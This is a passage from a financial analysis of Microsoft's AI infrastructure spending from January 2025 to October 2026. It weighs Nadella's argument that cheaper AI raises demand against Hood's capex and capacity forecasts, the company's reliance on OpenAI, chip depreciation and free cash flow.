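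Spending across the industry has also risen. An estimate in Excess Returns' *Full Transcript* (2026), an interview with the technology analyst Azeem Azhar, put it at $110 billion over twelve months, and at $175 billion a year at the June 2026 rate. That includes what OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers pay cloud companies for training, so part of it depends on investors' money rather than sales to customers. The increase rules out the simplest fear of January 2025, that cheaper AI would shrink the market, but it doesn't show how much customers would have spent if prices had stayed high.

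### Demand without profit

Nadella could be right about demand and Microsoft's shareholders could still lose money. The table above assumed that prices fall because each token needs less computing. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, name competition as another cause. If competition halves the price and the elasticity is 0.5, usage rises by about 41%. Each token takes as much computing as before, so a cloud company such as Microsoft would need 41% more computing, which would benefit Nvidia, but would earn 29% less revenue.

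Competition has increased. According to OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026), the number of developers offering the best performance available at some price rose from two to eight in three years. The number of companies hosting models on OpenRouter grew from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, and more than 20 of them sometimes offered the same open-source model. Quartz reported a further concern from the independent analyst Dave Friedman, who argues that growing demand is using up the cost savings from efficiency, so some AI companies will earn much less than their investors hope. Ordinary software largely avoids this problem because serving one more user costs almost nothing.

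Customers do not treat all models as interchangeable, and computing capacity is scarce. Both facts have protected profits so far. Open-source models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar test scores, but closed models still handled most of OpenRouter's tokens in 2025, and their developers rarely cut the price of an existing model. In Zhang and Zhang's model, providers can charge well above their running costs while their machines are nearly full, because no competitor has the spare capacity to undercut them. That protection weakens as companies build more data centres. On the January call, Hood said she expected Microsoft's AI capacity to roughly match near-term demand by the end of June 2025.

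Nadella argued that Microsoft would gain whichever models customers chose. He agreed that DeepSeek's innovations would become a commodity and said customers would benefit most. He expected them to run more AI on Azure or Windows PCs, which made cheaper AI "all good news" for a company that sells both. Microsoft added R1 to Azure's model catalogue on the day of the call and said smaller versions would soon run on its newest PCs. When an analyst asked whether it mattered if customers chose open or proprietary models, Nadella replied that most applications would use several models and that Microsoft was investing in the software to manage them.

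This is a good answer to the risk of backing the wrong model, although Microsoft still has a large stake in OpenAI. It is weaker against a price war in computing, because other clouds can host the same free models, and Azure earns nothing from a model that runs on a customer's own PC. Nadella argued more convincingly that AI applications also need ordinary storage and databases, which Azure sells alongside the models. The number of applications that combined OpenAI's models with Azure's databases and application services had more than doubled in a year, but Microsoft did not say how much their owners spent.

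## Did the case for spending more hold up?

Demand has supported the case for spending more. Customers bought computing faster than Microsoft could install it, and in October 2026 the company was still short of capacity, more than a year after Hood had expected it to catch up. It is less certain that the spending will pay off. OpenAI alone accounts for a large part of the orders, and nobody will know for years whether the new chips will earn back their cost before they become obsolete.

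### The dispute in January 2025

Sceptics could point out that Microsoft's capex from October to December 2024 was $22.6 billion, about seven times its AI business's quarterly revenue at the $13 billion annual run rate. Some of that spending was for ordinary cloud services, but the gap was still wide. In cash, capex used $15.8 billion of the $22.3 billion Microsoft's operations brought in, leaving free cash flow of $6.5 billion. If DeepSeek's methods spread, Microsoft might have to cut its AI prices before its new data centres had paid for themselves.

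Hood answered that customers had already placed the orders. On Microsoft's January call, she said the company had $298 billion in contracted revenue that it had not yet recognised, up 34%. Microsoft expected to recognise about 40% of that within a year and needed the data centres to deliver the services. But the total includes Office subscriptions as well as Azure, so only part of it required new AI chips.

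Nadella said Microsoft was buying hardware gradually and building a "fungible fleet" around the world that could switch between training, inference and ordinary cloud work. More than half of its spending on cloud and AI went to long-lived assets such as land and buildings, which it expected to use for 15 years or more. These are the most flexible part of the fleet, because a building can take new chips every few years, while a GPU is a poor substitute for the ordinary processors that run most business software.

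On Meta's earnings call that evening, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argued that heavy spending on infrastructure would be a strategic advantage over time. His claim is hard to test because Meta's largest competitors were also spending heavily.

### Hood's forecasts and what happened

Hood also made four forecasts on the January call that outsiders could check later:

- Capex would stay at a similar level for the next two quarters.
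- It would grow more slowly in FY2026 than in FY2025.
- More of it would go to short-lived assets, mainly servers and chips.
- AI capacity would roughly match near-term demand by the end of June 2025.

The table shows what Microsoft reported from then until October 2026. Capex includes finance leases.

| Quarter | Azure growth | Capex | Contracted revenue | Hood on capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
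| Oct–Dec 2024 (FY2025 Q2) | 31% | $22.6bn | $298bn | Roughly enough by June 2025 |
| Jan–Mar 2025 | 33% | $21.4bn | $315bn | Some AI shortages beyond June |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | 39% | $24.2bn | $368bn | Short until about December 2025 |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | 40% | $34.9bn | $392bn | Short until at least June 2026 |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | 39% | $37.5bn | $625bn | Demand exceeds supply |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | 40% | $31.9bn | $627bn | Short until at least the end of 2026 |
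| Apr–Jun 2026 | 43% | $41.0bn | $678bn | Demand exceeds supply |
| Jul–Sep 2026 (FY2027 Q1) | 48% | $45.2bn | $677bn | Demand exceeds supply |

Hood's forecast for the next two quarters was accurate, as capex averaged $22.8 billion. Her forecast that growth would slow in FY2026 was wrong. She repeated it in April 2025, but in October she said capex would grow faster than in FY2025 because demand and contracted revenue were rising and Microsoft needed more chips. The company had spent $34.9 billion in the latest quarter, against the $30 billion it predicted in July, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025), an independent advisory firm. Capex for FY2026 came to $145.3 billion, up 65%, after growth of about 58% the year before.

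Microsoft's spending shifted toward short-lived assets, as Hood had predicted. These assets made up less than half of cloud and AI spending in January 2025 and about two-thirds of all capital spending a year later.

She had to revise the capacity forecast more than once. In April 2025 she said that demand was growing "a bit faster" than Microsoft could open data centres. In October she said, "I thought we were going to catch up. We are not." Both forecasts failed because she had underestimated demand, whereas the sceptics had expected her to overestimate it.

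A shortage is imperfect evidence of demand. Any seller can run short by charging too little, and Microsoft's shortage also depends partly on its own choices. Azure's customers get the capacity left after the company has supplied Copilot and its researchers and replaced old servers. Hood said in January 2026 that Azure would have grown by more than 40%, instead of 39%, if it had received all the GPUs installed in the previous two quarters. Nadella said in October 2025 that Microsoft also refused demand that was too concentrated in one customer, one place or one kind of computing.

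But weak demand did not seem to be the reason prices were too low. In October 2026 Hood said that tokens from high-quality models had sold for more than Microsoft expected, according to 凤凰网's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026), a Chinese news report. On the July call, she had said that Microsoft's engineers were getting more work out of existing chips and that customers had quickly bought the extra capacity, which Microsoft (2026) counted among the reasons Azure beat its forecast. Nadella had predicted this response to greater efficiency. But these sales are weaker support for the Jevons paradox than they appear to be, because customers who are already waiting will buy extra capacity even without a price cut.

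### The cancelled leases of early 2025

In February 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled some data-centre leases in the United States. The news came a month after the DeepSeek sell-off and looked like a sign that the company doubted its own argument. On Microsoft's April call, Keith Weiss of Morgan Stanley asked about such reports and about Nadella's own comments on a possible future oversupply of GPUs.

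Nadella replied that Microsoft had been adjusting what it built and leased for 10 to 15 years. He did not want one huge data centre in one region when customers were spread around the world, or a fleet designed for a kind of training that might soon change. Hood added that some sites can take five to seven years to plan and build, so plans have to change along the way.

Microsoft's later spending supports them. On the same call, Hood left planned capex for the half-year unchanged. From July to September 2025, Microsoft took on $11.1 billion of finance leases, mainly for large data-centre sites. The cancellations therefore look like a change in where and how Microsoft expanded rather than a retreat, although it might later have had a use for the space.

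### The share fall of January 2026

A year after the 6.2% fall, Microsoft's shares dropped about 10% when it reported results for October to December 2025. Azure had grown 39%, far faster than a year earlier, but capex had risen 66% and free cash flow had fallen to $5.9 billion. Microsoft forecast that Azure's growth would slow slightly, to 37% or 38%. Weiss told Hood on Microsoft's call that investors were worried about the return on the spending. She answered that they should not judge the spending by Azure alone, since many of the new chips went to Copilot and research.

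Contracted revenue had more than doubled, to $625 billion, but this did little to calm investors because about 45% of it came from OpenAI. OpenAI accounted for an even larger share of the increase, more than three-quarters, mostly through a $250 billion commitment to Azure in October 2025. Contracted revenue from other customers had grown 28% in a year to about $344 billion, which implies that it was about $269 billion in January 2025. That leaves about $29 billion for OpenAI at that time, compared with $281 billion a year later.

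In January 2025, Hood cited contracted revenue as evidence that Microsoft was building for customers who had already signed. A year later, the same measure mainly showed how heavily Microsoft was relying on one of those customers.

### The results of October 2026

Azure revenue grew 48% to $33.2 billion in the July to September 2026 quarter, Bishop reported in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* (2026). Analysts had expected growth of 44.8%. It was the first time Microsoft had given Azure's revenue for a single quarter in dollars. Microsoft's shares rose about 2.5% in after-hours trading.

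Some of the apparent acceleration may come from a change in definition. Microsoft went from three reporting segments to two that quarter, as 陆 noted in *微软最新财报出炉* (2026). It also shortened the name of the growth measure from "Azure and other cloud services" to "Azure" in its *FY27 Q1* results. If the new measure leaves out slower-growing products, growth will look faster.

The effect cannot be large. On the new measure, revenue grew 48% to $33.2 billion, so it was $22.4 billion a year earlier. On the old measure, Azure's revenue was about $106 billion in FY2026, which suggests roughly $23 billion for that year's first quarter if revenue rose steadily through the year. If Microsoft had removed products worth the $0.6 billion difference, and these were not growing at all, growth on the old measure would have been about 47%, still well above the previous quarter's 43%.

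Capex was $45.2 billion, twice the level of January 2025 but below the forecast of more than $50 billion. Hood said some computing capacity from outside suppliers had arrived late (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). She expected capex of about $170 billion for calendar 2026.

In April she had expected about $190 billion, but most of the reduction comes from an accounting change. In July 2026, Microsoft raised the estimated life of its data centres from 15 to 25 years. Under American accounting rules, a lease usually counts as a finance lease if it runs for most of an asset's life. A 15-year lease covers the whole life of a 15-year building but only 60% of the life of a 25-year one, so many new leases no longer count as capex, although Microsoft still has to pay the rent. This change alone cut the forecast to $175 billion. It also makes capex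 from July 2026 look lower than it would have under the old estimate, and helps explain why short-lived assets rose to about three-quarters of the total.

### Who is paying for the growth

In January 2025, Microsoft's quarterly capex was about seven times its quarterly AI revenue, which favoured the sceptics. The ratio had fallen to about three and a half by April 2026, when Microsoft reported that its AI business's annual revenue run rate had nearly tripled to $37 billion. But if about 70% of that revenue came from OpenAI, as Bloomberg's and Microsoft's figures for the fiscal year suggest, the improvement depended largely on one customer.

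OpenAI was also losing money, and Microsoft's share of those losses reduced Microsoft's profit by $3.1 billion from July to September 2025. A year later Microsoft recorded a gain of $0.2 billion on the same investment, but OpenAI had not necessarily become profitable. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft began to record its share of the change in OpenAI's net assets, which also rise when new investors put in money.

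Anthropic is a smaller risk. Herrera reported that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. That is nearly $7 billion a year, about 5% of Azure's annual revenue at its current pace. The promise protects Microsoft if Anthropic needs less computing than it expects, but not if Anthropic runs out of money. Microsoft owns shares in both companies, so a crisis at either would reduce the value of its investment as well as its revenue.

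Hood and Nadella say that Microsoft's business is broad. In July 2026, Hood reported that customers other than the developers of leading AI models accounted for all the growth in contracted revenue since April, about $51 billion, and nearly 90% of the year's cloud revenue. But the cloud total of $214 billion includes Microsoft 365, the subscription version of Office, which makes the AI developers' share look smaller. Their share is more than $21 billion, equal to about a fifth of Azure's revenue.

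In October, Nadella dismissed the idea of selling a lot of capacity to "like four customers" for a few quarters of growth. "That's not a business, as far as I'm concerned," he said, as quoted in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026). He wanted to build up sales to ordinary companies over a decade. The aim is sensible, but OpenAI's orders had supplied most of the growth in contracted revenue in 2025. In the quarter to September 2026, new contracts fell 12% from a year earlier, partly because the earlier quarter had included an unusually large Azure order.

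It is also unclear how much of Azure's faster growth comes from AI. Directions on Microsoft noted in October 2025 that Microsoft had stopped publishing AI's contribution. That quarter, Azure beat expectations mainly because large customers bought more of its core infrastructure, while AI sales were about as forecast.

### How long the chips will last

Microsoft spreads the cost of a server over six years, but in January 2026 its contracts had an average of about two and a half years left to run. Mark Moerdler of Bernstein asked Hood how investors could be sure that the machines would keep earning money after the contracts ended. She replied that short Office contracts pull down the average. She said customers had already contracted for most of the useful life of many of the GPUs Microsoft was buying, and some of the largest customers had contracted for all of it.

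This is a good answer if the customers can pay. If OpenAI could not, Microsoft would have to find someone else to rent chips that might be several years old. Nadella's argument for buying gradually adds to this worry, because each better generation of hardware makes the old chips less valuable. But he points out that better software keeps older chips useful, and that in 2025 Microsoft was still improving the performance of Nvidia's A100s, which date from 2020.

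The choice of six years affects reported profit, but not yet by much. Microsoft spent about $91 billion on short-lived assets in FY2026. Spread over six years, that is an expense of about $15 billion a year. Spread over four, it is about $23 billion. The difference, nearly $8 billion, is 5% of that year's $155 billion operating profit. The difference would grow for several years if Microsoft kept buying at that pace.

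The build-out has so far lowered the gross margin of Microsoft's cloud business, from 70% in late 2024 to 65% in mid-2026. But the business's revenue grew so much that its gross profit still rose, from about $29 billion to $39 billion a quarter.

When Moerdler asked in July 2026 what would happen if the industry had overbuilt, Hood said Microsoft could quickly slow its purchases of chips, which are its largest cost. Nadella said everyone was reading about 1873, when a financial panic ended an American railway boom. He accepted that there would be ups and downs but thought the long-term shift to AI was clear. Microsoft has not had to test how quickly it can slow its purchases, because demand has not fallen. Slowing them would not recover the money already spent on chips. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together expected to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, so the shortage that supports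 prices could end even if demand keeps growing.

### Dearer parts and free cash flow

Higher prices for memory and other components mean that Microsoft gets less capacity for its money. They accounted for about $25 billion of the $190 billion in capex that Hood forecast in April 2026, so growth in capex overstates how quickly the company is expanding. Microsoft still added about a gigawatt of capacity from April to June 2026 and expected to roughly double its total in two years. The more expensive parts will reduce profits gradually, because the company spreads their cost over six years too.

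Microsoft's free cash flow has held up better than the sceptics feared. It was $67 billion in FY2026, because cash from operations grew along with spending. But this figure leaves out $28 billion of new finance leases, which commit the company to years of payments. Subtracting them leaves about $39 billion, less than the $43 billion Microsoft returned to shareholders in dividends and share repurchases.

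Microsoft's cash capex reached $39.4 billion in the quarter to September 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. Hood expects free cash flow to remain positive in FY2027, but it could still fall steeply. Meta's free cash flow had already turned negative by October 2026, and its shares fell when it reported this.
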